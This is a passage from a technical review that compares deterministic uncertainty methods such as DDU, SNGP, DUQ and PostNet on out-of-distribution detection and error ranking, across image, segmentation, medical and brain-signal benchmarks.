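DDU did well in one ImageNet comparison and poorly in the other. On ImageNet-O, Mukhoti and colleagues found that it beat softmax entropy by 0.088 with a ResNet-50. With the wider Wide-ResNet-50-2, DDU reached 0.632, compared with 0.504 for softmax entropy and 0.580 for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU reached only 0.517, and the ensemble's mutual information reached 0.566. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, DDU was 0.096 below the ordinary network on near images.

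The choice of OOD images probably explains part of the conflict. ImageNet-O contains pictures selected because a ResNet-50 assigned them to an ImageNet class with high confidence. This selection puts softmax scores at a disadvantage and explains why they were close to guessing, while a density does not use that confidence. DDU's advantage on ImageNet-O therefore shows that density can catch some confident mistakes, but it does not predict the result on unselected images. An AUROC of 0.594 is also low, since it means the score ranks about four in ten pairs of in-distribution and OOD images in the wrong order.

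Training may explain another part of the difference. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for 90 epochs. Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained weights for only 20 epochs, so spectral normalisation had less time to shape the features.

Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, raised the ordinary network's AUROC in the benchmark from 0.779 to 0.803 on far images and from 0.777 to 0.788 on near images. Both results are higher than those of DDU, SNGP and PostNet. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, but it changes how inputs rank by softmax uncertainty. DDU kept its lead on CIFAR-10, where temperature scaling reached 0.919 on far images and 0.874 on near ones.

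### What the independent benchmark adds

Hofman and colleagues used the same base network for every method on a given dataset and mostly kept the settings from the original papers. They evaluated each method with its own epistemic score, on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images. The far-OOD result for CIFAR-10 is an average over handwritten digits, SVHN, textures and scenes.

The CIFAR-10 results confirm the DDU paper's main finding with a smaller network. DDU beat the ordinary ResNet-18 by 0.027 on near out-of-distribution images and 0.023 on far ones, and performed about as well as an ensemble of ten networks. DUQ, SNGP and PostNet all scored below the ordinary network on both. Settings copied from papers may not suit a new network, so these results show how the methods perform without much tuning, not the best each can achieve.

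SNGP ranked differently in the DDU paper, where it beat softmax entropy at detecting CIFAR-100 images. One likely reason is that Hofman and colleagues drew 100 samples from its Gaussian process and used their mutual information as the score, not the entropy of their average. Few CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous, so predictive entropy may separate the datasets better.

The choice of score can also strongly affect the results. In another experiment in the benchmark, Hofman and colleagues kept the trained SNGP models but replaced the entropy-based score with one based on the probability of the leading class, and AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.847 to 0.563. The replacement score is zero whenever all the samples give the same class the highest probability, so it does not reflect differences that the entropy-based score does, such as one sample giving "cat" 60% and another giving it 95%.

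Ensembles are also sensitive to this choice. The ten networks scored 0.928 on far images with mutual information. The same networks scored 0.952 with a credal method, which uses the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. This improvement of 0.024 is about as large as DDU's lead over the ordinary network, so comparisons that use only the standard ensemble score may understate what an ensemble can do.

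PostNet's scores of 0.547 and 0.564 on ImageNet are close to chance. The cause must be the features or the densities that PostNet learned from them. The prior's weight with 1,000 classes cannot explain the scores, because the benchmark ranked inputs by total evidence and the prior adds the same amount to every input, so it does not change the ranking.

Hofman and colleagues tested NatPN only on CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.256 on near images and 0.220 on far ones. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that NatPN usually assigned more evidence to OOD images than to familiar ones. Reversing the score would give 0.744 and 0.780. Hofman and colleagues do not discuss the cause. NatPN was also the worst method at rejecting wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, which suggests that training went badly or that its settings were unsuitable. In its original experiments, NatPN performed about as well as PostNet, so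 the benchmark result is weak evidence against the method.

### NUQ and the tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Kotelevskii and colleagues compared DUQ and DDU with their own method, NUQ, which replaces DDU's Gaussians with a local estimate. For a new input, NUQ finds the nearest training examples in feature space and weights their labels by a kernel that falls with distance. The weighted shares are the class probabilities. For two classes, the epistemic uncertainty is

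U_e = 2 √(2/π) · τ, with τ² = C σ² / (N p)

Here p is the density of the training features at the input, N is the number of training examples, σ² is the variance of the label at that input, and C is a constant that depends on the kernel. With everything else fixed, dividing the density by 100 multiplies the epistemic uncertainty by 10.

Because NUQ's estimate is local, it does not require each class to form a single normally distributed cluster. Kotelevskii and colleagues compared NUQ with DDU on the two-moons dataset. The two gave similar results with 2,000 training points, but with only 200, DDU's scores became rough and missed the uncertain region between the crescents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, because the NUQ score used was total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity between classes, while DDU measures that ambiguity separately with softmax entropy.

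DUQ also did worse than DDU on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which supports the ranking from CIFAR-10. However, the absolute figures from Kotelevskii and colleagues are inconsistent with those in the DDU paper. They report 0.714 for DUQ on ImageNet-O, while the DDU paper reports only 0.594 and 0.632 for DDU with residual networks. Combining the two papers would therefore rank DUQ above DDU, although DUQ did worse wherever the same researchers tested both on these image datasets.

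### Corrupted images as OOD inputs

Mukhoti and colleagues also treated the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C as OOD inputs. At each severity level, they measured how well a score separated corrupted images from the original test images and averaged AUROC over corruption types. They compared softmax entropy, SNGP, an ensemble and DDU on four network architectures, and report that DDU beat the other single-pass methods on all four. They plotted the results as curves by severity and gave no table of values.

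A mildly corrupted image is almost the same as the original, so even a good score should separate the two poorly at low severity and better as the damage increases. Severity also affects how useful detection is. If a detector flags every foggy image and the classifier is still 95% accurate in light fog, the classifier is right on 95% of the images flagged there. In dense fog that halves its accuracy, it is wrong on about half of them.

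### Pretrained models and other kinds of data

There is much less evidence for pretrained transformers and language models than for image networks trained on CIFAR. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) introduces a method that converts the logits of a pretrained model into evidential ones, and compares it with DUQ and SNGP on image classification and question answering. The new method gave better uncertainty estimates than both in every setting except the one that paired the question sets OpenBookQA and MMLU. The paper suggests that DUQ does worse because it needs a separate matrix for each class, and SNGP because it has to learn a covariance for each class. The experiment favours a method designed for pretrained models, but Liu and colleagues had already used SNGP successfully with a pretrained BERT model to detect unknown requests.

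DUQ's difficulty with many classes also appears in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026), which tests it on photographs of 200 bird species and 120 dog breeds. DUQ's accuracy was 1.6% on the birds and 12.9% on the dogs, where guessing would give 0.5% and 0.8%. Its OOD scores are of little practical interest here because the network has hardly learned to recognise the classes it was trained on.

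DDU's advantage on small images did not carry over to brain signals. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tests OOD detection for brain–computer interfaces that recognise which movement a person is imagining. DDU and DUQ performed about equally, with no significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.11). Both did significantly worse than softmax confidence, an energy score computed from the logits, a nearest-neighbour method, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble.

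## Calibration on corrupted and shifted data compared

The methods rank differently when the task is to predict errors on shifted data. The main comparison, by Postels and colleagues, tested how well each score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, because expected calibration error (ECE) does not apply to scores that are distances or densities. SNGP usually did better than an ordinary softmax network. DDU's density did worse than every other score, although it is one of the best detectors of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10.

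### The area under the lift curve

The study uses the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, and a new metric, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). To compute the rAULC, sort the N predictions from least to most uncertain and let F_i be the accuracy of the first i. In a random order, F_i would on average equal the overall accuracy A. The area under the lift curve (AULC) is the average relative improvement on A:

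AULC = (1/N) Σ_i F_i / A − 1

The rAULC divides a method's AULC by the AULC of a perfect order, which puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. A perfect order scores 1, a random order scores 0 on average, and a misleading order scores below 0.

Suppose a model makes four predictions and gets two right, so A is 0.5.

| Order, from least to most uncertain | F₁ to F₄ | AULC | rAULC | AUROC |
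|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, wrong | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| right, wrong, right, wrong | 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| right, wrong, wrong, right | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| wrong, right, right, wrong | 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.29 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the four accuracies average 0.67, which is 1.33 times A, so the AULC is 0.33. Dividing by 0.58 gives an rAULC of 0.57.

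The last two orders have the same AUROC, but the one that starts with an error has a much lower rAULC. An error in first place lowers the accuracy at every cutoff, while an error further down affects only the later ones. The rAULC therefore suits a user who wants to accept only the most certain predictions. Dividing by the perfect score also makes models of different accuracy easier to compare, because even a perfect order would have an AULC of only 0.25 if the model got three of the four predictions right.

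### Corrupted CIFAR images

Postels and colleagues trained each method on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested it on the corrupted versions, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. According to the main text, every method used a ResNet-50, although the appendix lists a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. For each corruption type, they pooled the clean test images with all five severity levels and computed both metrics, then averaged the results over corruption types and five training runs. Accuracy falls as severity rises, so pooling favours any score that increases with severity, and this should help a density that detects corruption.

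They ranked predictions by the largest kernel value for DUQ, the Dempster–Shafer score for SNGP, the log density for DDU and the evidence for the leading class for PostNet. For Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble, they used mutual information. The table also includes MIR, which Postels and other colleagues introduced in 2020. MIR fits Gaussians to the features, as DDU does, but it counters feature collapse by also training the network to reconstruct the input image. The accuracies are for clean images.

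| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-10-C rAULC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | 61.0% | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 61.5% | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 62.8% | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 61.1% | 0.788 | 0.623 |
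| MIR | 88.9% | 0.790 | 0.697 | 61.7% | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| PostNet | 88.2% | 0.784 | 0.676 | 52.0% | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 60.9% | 0.635 | 0.339 |

Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble ranked errors best on both datasets. SNGP came next and was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy on all four measures. DDU's AUROC was lower than softmax entropy's by 0.109 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.127 on CIFAR-100-C.

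PostNet had almost the same AUROC as softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C but a lower rAULC, which suggests that more of its errors were among its most certain predictions. On clean CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy was only 52%, compared with 61% for the softmax network. Postels and colleagues explain that PostNet's flows need features with at most about ten dimensions to train stably, which is too few for 100 classes. PostNet's rAULC on CIFAR-100-C was still slightly higher than that of softmax entropy, because the metric corrects for accuracy and can be good even when the classifier is poor.

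DUQ's result is for a version without its gradient penalty, and there is no result for CIFAR-100, where DUQ did not converge.

### Street scenes

The second set of tests used semantic segmentation, with each pixel counting as one prediction. Cityscapes-C applies the same 15 types of corruption as CIFAR-10-C to street photographs. For a more realistic shift, Postels and colleagues created the CARLA-C dataset with CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the network on midday scenes and tested it on scenes where they lowered the sun in steps from directly overhead to 5° below the horizon, or increased the rain in four steps. The network was a dilated ResNet, which suits segmentation.

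Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones on clean images, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Cityscapes mIoU | Cityscapes-C AUROC | Cityscapes-C rAULC | CARLA mIoU | CARLA-C AUROC | CARLA-C rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.503 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.506 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.410 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
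| Ensemble | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.428 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.424 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.504 | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

On Cityscapes-C, the results resemble those on the CIFAR images. On CARLA-C, DDU's AUROC was 0.467, which is worse than guessing. When a correctly classified pixel was paired with a misclassified one, DDU gave the correct pixel the higher uncertainty slightly more than half the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to only 0.533, so the density contained almost no information about which pixels were wrong.

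Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but on CARLA-C, the most realistic of the four tests, it was slightly behind on both metrics. Softmax entropy from an ordinary network had the highest rAULC of all the methods on CARLA-C, and only the ensemble had a higher AUROC.

Softmax entropy can still miss large errors. In an example with the sun 5° below the horizon, all the models shown labelled the sky as a building. The softmax model was the most confident in this mistake and was uncertain mainly along the edges of objects.

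### Why a density can detect a shift but miss the errors

A corruption can make an image look unfamiliar without making it harder to classify. For example, suppose cats and dogs are equally common and each class has a one-dimensional feature with variance 1, centred at −2 for cats and 2 for dogs. A corruption could move some dog images away from the cats and others towards them.

| Dog image | Feature | Density | Prediction | Softmax entropy |
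|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0.20 | Dog, 99.97% | 0.004 bits |
| Moved away from the cats | 5 | 0.002 | Dog, almost 100% | Almost 0 bits |
| Moved towards the cats | −0.5 | 0.074 | Cat, 88% | 0.53 bits |

Both corrupted images have a lower density than the clean one, so density detects the corruption perfectly. But the correct prediction at 5 has a far lower density than the wrong one at −0.5, so a user who rejects the image with the lowest density will discard a correct prediction and keep the error. Entropy does not show that the image at 5 is corrupted, but it is highest for the wrong prediction, as it should be.

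Postels and colleagues give a similar explanation. Position in feature space helps indicate whether a prediction is right, but features also contain other information, and the density depends on all of it. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the same point with a classifier that has a single input. If the training data lie close to the decision boundary, the classifier learns where the classes meet and still does well on distant inputs, whereas if they lie only at the extremes, it does badly in the middle. Both shifts move inputs far from the training data, but only the second causes many errors.

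The appendix of the Postels study offers another reason, which is that a density fitted to one trained network reflects variation in the inputs but not uncertainty about the network's weights. This cannot be the whole explanation, because softmax entropy also comes from one network with fixed weights and ranked errors better.

One possible repair is to let the density change the class probabilities. *Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023) scales a normalising-flow density to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the logits by it, so confidence falls as an input becomes less familiar. It also retrains the output layer with the density in place, and reports results competitive with leading methods on shifted CIFAR images. In the example above, however, the repair would backfire. If we scale the densities so that the clean image gets 1 and leave the output layer unchanged, confidence falls to 56%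 for the correct prediction at 5 but only to 68% for the wrong one at −0.5. The method helps when errors become more common as density falls, and whether they do depends on the shift.

### How far the results count against DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU's density only to measure how familiar an input is. DDU's class probabilities come from its softmax and are well calibrated on ordinary test images. After temperature scaling, DDU had an ECE of 0.85% on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary softmax network, compared with 1.55% for DUQ, 1.8% for SNGP and 0.76% for an ensemble of five. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 4.10% for DDU, 4.62% for the softmax network, 4.33% for SNGP and 3.32% for the ensemble. The poor results on shifted data concern the density score, so they do not show that DDU's probabilities are wrong. However, these ECEs were measured on clean images, and the probabilities may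 be less well calibrated under blur or fog.

The difference in purpose only partly excuses DDU's results. Mutual information also measures epistemic uncertainty, and Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble, when using it, ranked errors better than softmax entropy did in most of the tests. A likely reason is that mutual information measures disagreement about the class, which a density does not measure. Mukhoti and colleagues also advise users not to trust predictions on low-density inputs. If those predictions are no more likely to be wrong than others, users who follow this advice will discard good predictions.

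The study's DDU models were also much weaker than the original ones. Postels and colleagues reached 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% in the DDU paper. Their density detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.979, and CIFAR-100 images with 0.638, compared with 0.913. A density that barely separates CIFAR-10 images from house numbers will probably not rank errors well either, so the CIFAR-10 results are not evidence that a good out-of-distribution detector ranks errors poorly.

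The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence that the two tasks differ. DDU detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.809, ahead of the ensemble's 0.741, but ranked errors worst of all the methods, at 0.635.

MIR also uses Gaussian densities, but it scored 0.117 higher than DDU on CIFAR-10-C and 0.277 higher on CARLA-C. Much of DDU's deficit in those tests must therefore come from its features or training rather than from its use of a density. MIR still scored below softmax entropy on three of the four datasets. But Mukhoti and colleagues had found that DDU's density matched errors better than softmax entropy did on the unshifted Pascal VOC photographs.

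Postels and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent in scores that use only distances or densities, and they advise against such scores when uncertainty has to track errors. Gillis and Trappenberg cite the study for the milder claim that the reliability of these scores depends on architecture and training. The differences between MIR and DDU fit the milder claim, but the advice is still sensible for anyone who has not tested a density score on their own data.

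### SNGP and DUE in later tests

Postels and colleagues left DUE out of these results because they expected it to add little to the SNGP results. The two methods approximate the Gaussian process differently and used different scores, so SNGP's advantage over softmax entropy may not hold for DUE.

Slavutsky and Blei tested DUE and SNGP in a small simulation. The task was to predict a yes-or-no label from one input between 0 and 1, but the training data contained no inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, where the more probable label changes. Uncertainty should be highest in this gap. DUE predicted the labels well, but its variance rose at the edges and not in the gap. SNGP's variance rose in the gap, but its predictions were consistently too low. The network had only eight hidden units, so the test shows a possible fault but is weak evidence about large image models. Slavutsky and Blei also trained both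 methods on a subset of CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images, but they report only accuracy, which does not show whether the uncertainty was useful.

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) reports SNGP's negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10-C. This is the average of −log p for the true class, and it depends on both accuracy and calibration. Lower is better, and a uniform guess over ten classes scores 2.30. From the mildest setting to the most severe, SNGP's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 50.8%, and its negative log-likelihood rose from 0.81 to 1.75. With an ordinary output layer, the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.84 to 1.72. SNGP was slightly better at the mildest setting and slightly worse at the most severe, so it gave little benefit under strong corruption. Both models were much less accurate than the Wide ResNets in the original SNGP experiments, and stronger networks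 might behave differently.

### The disentanglement benchmark

Mucsányi and colleagues later tested whether uncertainty methods give separate scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, a property called disentanglement. They used a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but left DUQ out of the ImageNet tests. They trained each model with five random seeds and tuned each method's settings. The table gives the main ImageNet tasks. ImageNet-C applies corruptions like those of CIFAR-10-C to ImageNet images.

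| Task | Measure | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Detect corrupted images | AUROC, clean images against ImageNet-C at severity 2 | Mahalanobis method best, DDU worst at 0.675 |
| Match human disagreement | Rank correlation with the entropy of labels from several people | 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all methods |
| Predict errors | AUROC, wrong against right predictions | Most methods within 0.014 of an ordinary network, PostNet clearly better |
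| Abstain when uncertain | Average accuracy as the model rejects more and more of its least certain predictions | Above 0.91 for every method except Mahalanobis |
| Give calibrated probabilities | ECE | Temperature scaling much better than an ordinary network |

DDU's result on corrupted images conflicts with the DDU paper, where DDU's density detected corrupted CIFAR-10 images better than the other single-pass methods did. Part of the reason may again be that ImageNet has too few images per class to fit the Gaussians well.

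The benchmark does not test whether DDU's density predicts errors. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that DDU has no single score for overall uncertainty, and that adding density to entropy works poorly because the density term is usually much larger. For every task except OOD detection, they therefore used whichever score from DDU's softmax probabilities worked best.

The Mahalanobis method, which also fits Gaussians to features, is the closest comparison. It predicted errors poorly when tested on either clean or corrupted images alone. It did better when Mucsányi and colleagues mixed the two, because it could separate corrupted images from clean ones and the network made more mistakes on the corrupted ones. A score can therefore look useful for predicting errors on a mixed test set even if it can't find the errors among images of the same quality.

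Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that scores tailored to a task do best at it. The Mahalanobis method was the only one that trained on corrupted images, at the same severity as the test. It lost its advantage at severity 3, where two kinds of ensemble overtook it, and at severities 4 and 5 it fell below an ordinary network.

PostNet was strong at predicting errors, but its classifier was less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracy. They plotted SNGP's results without giving individual values, but report a rank correlation of at least 0.78 between aleatoric and epistemic scores for all twelve methods that output a distribution over class probabilities, including SNGP. SNGP's aleatoric score also fell from 0.201 to 0.058 when the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 10% to 100% of its full size, although more data should not reduce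 aleatoric uncertainty.

Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the ImageNet training set. But the entropy of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score had a rank correlation of only 0.15, so Mucsányi and colleagues recommend combining two separate scores. DDU also combines two separate scores, although its density score performed badly here.

On CIFAR-10, methods became worse at predicting errors as the corruption became more severe, but on ImageNet they predicted errors almost equally well even when accuracy fell below 25%. Their probabilities also remained better calibrated on ImageNet. The methods ranked differently on the two datasets, with rank correlations of 0.52 for the AUROC of predicting errors and 0.58 for rAULC. The CIFAR results of Postels and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about which method will predict errors best on larger images.

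### Cardiac imaging

In *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks*, Dawood, Ruijsink and colleagues (2024) trained a three-dimensional ResNet-50 on magnetic resonance images of the heart for two tasks: detecting image artefacts, and telling healthy hearts from those with one of four kinds of disease. The table gives averages over ten runs, except for the ensemble, which combines the ten ordinary networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.

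| Model | Artefacts, balanced accuracy | Artefacts, ECE | Diagnosis, balanced accuracy | Diagnosis, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 65% | 0.31 | 74% | 0.18 |
| DDU | 73% | 0.23 | 76% | 0.13 |
| Ensemble of ten | 69% | 0.20 | 80% | 0.15 |

Dawood and colleagues' version of DDU adds spectral normalisation to the fully connected layers and uses the softmax confidence, without fitting a density. The results therefore don't test DDU's density score, but they suggest that spectral normalisation may improve the softmax probabilities. Dawood and colleagues also tuned two more settings for DDU than for the ordinary network, which may account for some of the gain. The diagnosis test set contained only 50 patients, so the ECE measured on it is a rough estimate.

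Even after the improvement, confidence and accuracy differed by 23 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.23), a large error for a clinical tool. The training and test images also came from the same collections, so the study does not show whether the improvement would hold for images from a different scanner or hospital.

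## How training, architecture and feature constraints affect the results

Published comparisons of single-pass methods often change the output layer, the training recipe and the network all at once. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) changed only one component at a time in two methods, NatPN and DUE. Pretraining and the choice of network had large effects, the prior had almost none, and constraints on the feature extractor helped mainly on easy data.

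By default, they first trained the feature extractor as an ordinary classifier, then attached the uncertainty head and trained both together. Most of their results are for models trained on CIFAR-100, with AUROC averaged over five OOD sets: SVHN, unscaled SVHN, STL-10, CelebA and Camelyon (microscope images of tissue). Almost every model detects the unscaled images perfectly, so the averages understate the differences on the other four sets.

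In this study, NatPN has an epistemic OOD score, which is its evidence, and a predictive one, which is the entropy of its class probabilities. This entropy also rises for ambiguous inputs. DUE has only a predictive score.

Charpentier and colleagues also gave NatPN a more flexible normalising flow than the original radial one. On CIFAR-100, this raised its epistemic AUROC from 0.510 to 0.729, while accuracy hardly changed (71.1% and 71.6%). A weak flow may therefore have contributed to NatPN's poor result in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, who mostly kept the settings from the original papers.

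### Joint and sequential training

Joint training keeps updating the extractor's weights after the head is attached, while sequential training fixes them and updates only the head. Some runs also reset the extractor's last layer and retrained it. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | NatPN accuracy | NatPN epistemic AUROC | DUE predictive AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 71.1% | 0.639 | 0.747 |
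| Joint, last layer reset | 71.6% | 0.690 | 0.749 |
| Sequential | 72.0% | 0.535 | 0.748 |
| Sequential, last layer reset | 71.8% | 0.619 | 0.751 |

Joint training raised NatPN's epistemic AUROC by about 0.1, but it did not improve accuracy, and the predictive AUROC stayed at 0.75. Joint training made no difference for DUE. The two methods probably differ because a flow has difficulty fitting features that the extractor learned without it, whereas DUE's predictive entropy depends less on the exact shape of the feature density.

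Even with joint training, NatPN's epistemic AUROC on CelebA was only 0.289, so it usually assigned more evidence to celebrity faces than to CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100 has classes for men, women and children, which makes faces a questionable choice of OOD data.

In another experiment, Charpentier and colleagues gave the extractor and the head different learning rates, and they report that this improved both methods. However, their appendix gives the chosen CIFAR-100 rates twice, and the two versions disagree about which rates belong to which method. In both versions, one method's head has a learning rate 500 times higher than its extractor's, while the other method uses the same rate for both parts. Separate rates may therefore have mattered for only one of the two methods.

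### Pretraining

The largest effects came from the data used for pretraining. The next table gives results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50.

| Pretraining | NatPN accuracy | NatPN epistemic AUROC | NatPN predictive AUROC | DUE accuracy | DUE predictive AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 0.858 | 0.799 | 72.4% | 0.800 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 0.785 | 0.681 | 63.9% | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-100 with heavy noise | 72.5% | 0.735 | 0.687 | 72.1% | 0.749 |
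| CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 0.769 | 0.790 | 76.4% | 0.817 |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 0.891 | 0.850 | 82.4% | 0.902 |

DUE and NatPN both have a predictive score, and moving from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet pretraining raised its AUROC by 0.085 for DUE and 0.060 for NatPN. NatPN's epistemic AUROC rose by 0.122, but this is not comparable with DUE's gain because the epistemic score measures familiarity, while the predictive score also responds to ambiguity.

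The gaps between methods are often smaller. In the DDU paper's test on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, for example, the best and worst single-pass methods differ by 0.042. This is only a rough comparison because the networks and OOD sets differ, but comparing two methods is not very informative if only one used a pretrained extractor.

NatPN's gain from ImageNet pretraining is also measured against a weak baseline, the model pretrained on CIFAR-100. NatPN did better on every measure with no pretraining than with CIFAR-100 pretraining, and ImageNet pretraining raises the epistemic AUROC by only 0.033 over no pretraining. The model without pretraining had 200 epochs of joint training and the CIFAR-100 model had only 20, so some of the apparent benefit of ImageNet may come from the CIFAR-100 model's short joint training. Training length cannot explain everything, because the model pretrained on 10% of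 CIFAR-100 also had 200 joint epochs and was the least accurate.

ImageNet pretraining helped more on some OOD sets than on others. NatPN's epistemic AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.920 on SVHN but only from 0.581 to 0.648 on CelebA, where DUE's score fell slightly.

### Network, feature dimension and prior

Charpentier and colleagues then compared four networks on CIFAR-100. EfficientNetV2 is a newer convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer. The ResNet-50 results are the ImageNet-pretrained ones from the previous table.

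| Network | Parameters | NatPN accuracy | NatPN epistemic AUROC | DUE accuracy | DUE predictive AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.6 million | 80.3% | 0.818 | 78.9% | 0.880 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 84.2% | 0.891 | 82.4% | 0.902 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 21.4 million | 88.4% | 0.895 | 86.9% | 0.894 |
| Swin-T | 28.2 million | 88.0% | 0.902 | 86.9% | 0.899 |

They conclude that models with more parameters do better, but size does not fully explain the results, since EfficientNetV2 was about four percentage points more accurate than the larger ResNet-50. The two newer networks also improved accuracy much more than OOD detection, which hardly changed after ResNet-50.

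NatPN's epistemic AUROC on the unscaled images was 0.933 with Swin and 1.000 with the other three networks. NatPN's theorem about inputs far from the training data assumes linear layers and ReLU activations, so it does not cover Swin, which is a transformer.

More feature dimensions gave similar or better accuracy, especially for NatPN. Too many dimensions made NatPN's training numerically unstable on Camelyon and worsened its OOD detection, while DUE was less sensitive. The default for CIFAR was 64 dimensions, far above the maximum of about ten that Postels and colleagues suggested for PostNet. The more flexible flow may have made this possible.

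The prior had little effect. Across five kernels, DUE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from 71.7% to 71.9%, and its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.762. Changing the prior evidence or the entropy weight λ in NatPN did not consistently improve results either. Rescaling all the evidence leaves AUROC unchanged, so this fits the analysis by Shen and colleagues, in which λ sets the overall amount of evidence. A very large λ did reduce performance, and more so when the training labels contained little noise.

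### The evidence for and against feature constraints

The DUQ, DUE and DDU papers all report large gains from constraining the feature extractor. Only the DUQ paper's comparison kept the type of network the same. Its gain of 0.066 in AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN came from a gradient penalty that the later methods do not use.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the parts of the newer constraint separately by training NatPN and DUE without residual connections, with residual connections, and with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. On two-dimensional toy data, the residual connections were mainly responsible for preventing feature collapse. The complete constraint could improve OOD detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon. It also lowered accuracy on shifted data. They plotted these results without giving exact values and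 tested CIFAR images only at the mildest level of corruption, so it is unknown how much accuracy would fall under heavy corruption.

Coloured digits illustrate the trade-off. MNIST digits are white on black. Charpentier and colleagues set one colour channel to zero, which can turn a white 7 yellow without changing its shape. A classifier that ignores colour still recognises the yellow 7. If a constraint makes the features respond to colour, the yellow 7's features move away from those of the white 7s, which makes it easier to flag but harder to classify.

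The coloured digits are used both to measure accuracy under shift and as one of the OOD sets, so accuracy and OOD detection conflict by design on this dataset. The unconstrained network is better for users who want the model to read digits of any colour, and the constrained one is better if colour signals a fault.

With MIR's reconstruction training, the features still collapsed from two dimensions to one on the toy data. Reconstruction helped slightly on MNIST but not on CIFAR, where the reconstructed images lacked detail.

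### Does a stronger constraint rank errors better?

If constraints improve uncertainty estimates, stronger constraints should help more, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training each method with a range of regularisation strengths and rotating the test digits by up to 180°. They then correlated regularisation strength with the rAULC, using the Pearson coefficient, which measures a linear relationship, and the Spearman coefficient, which uses only ranks.

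| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Parameter | Stronger regularisation means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | −0.83 | −0.83 | Weight of the gradient penalty | A larger value |
| DDU | −0.30 | −0.43 | Limit on the spectral norm | A smaller value |
| SNGP | 0.58 | 0.61 | Limit on the spectral norm | A smaller value |
| MIR | 0.76 | 0.96 | Weight of the reconstruction loss | A larger value |

The signs of the coefficients for DDU and SNGP are ambiguous, because the paper does not state whether the table corrects for the reversed scale. If the coefficients refer to the limit itself, a tighter limit went with better ranking for DDU and worse ranking for SNGP. If they refer to the strength of the constraint, the reverse is true. Either way, a stronger constraint went with better ranking for only one of the three distance-based methods, and it clearly went with worse ranking for DUQ. Only MIR showed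 a clear benefit, on the same simple dataset where Charpentier and colleagues found that reconstruction helped.

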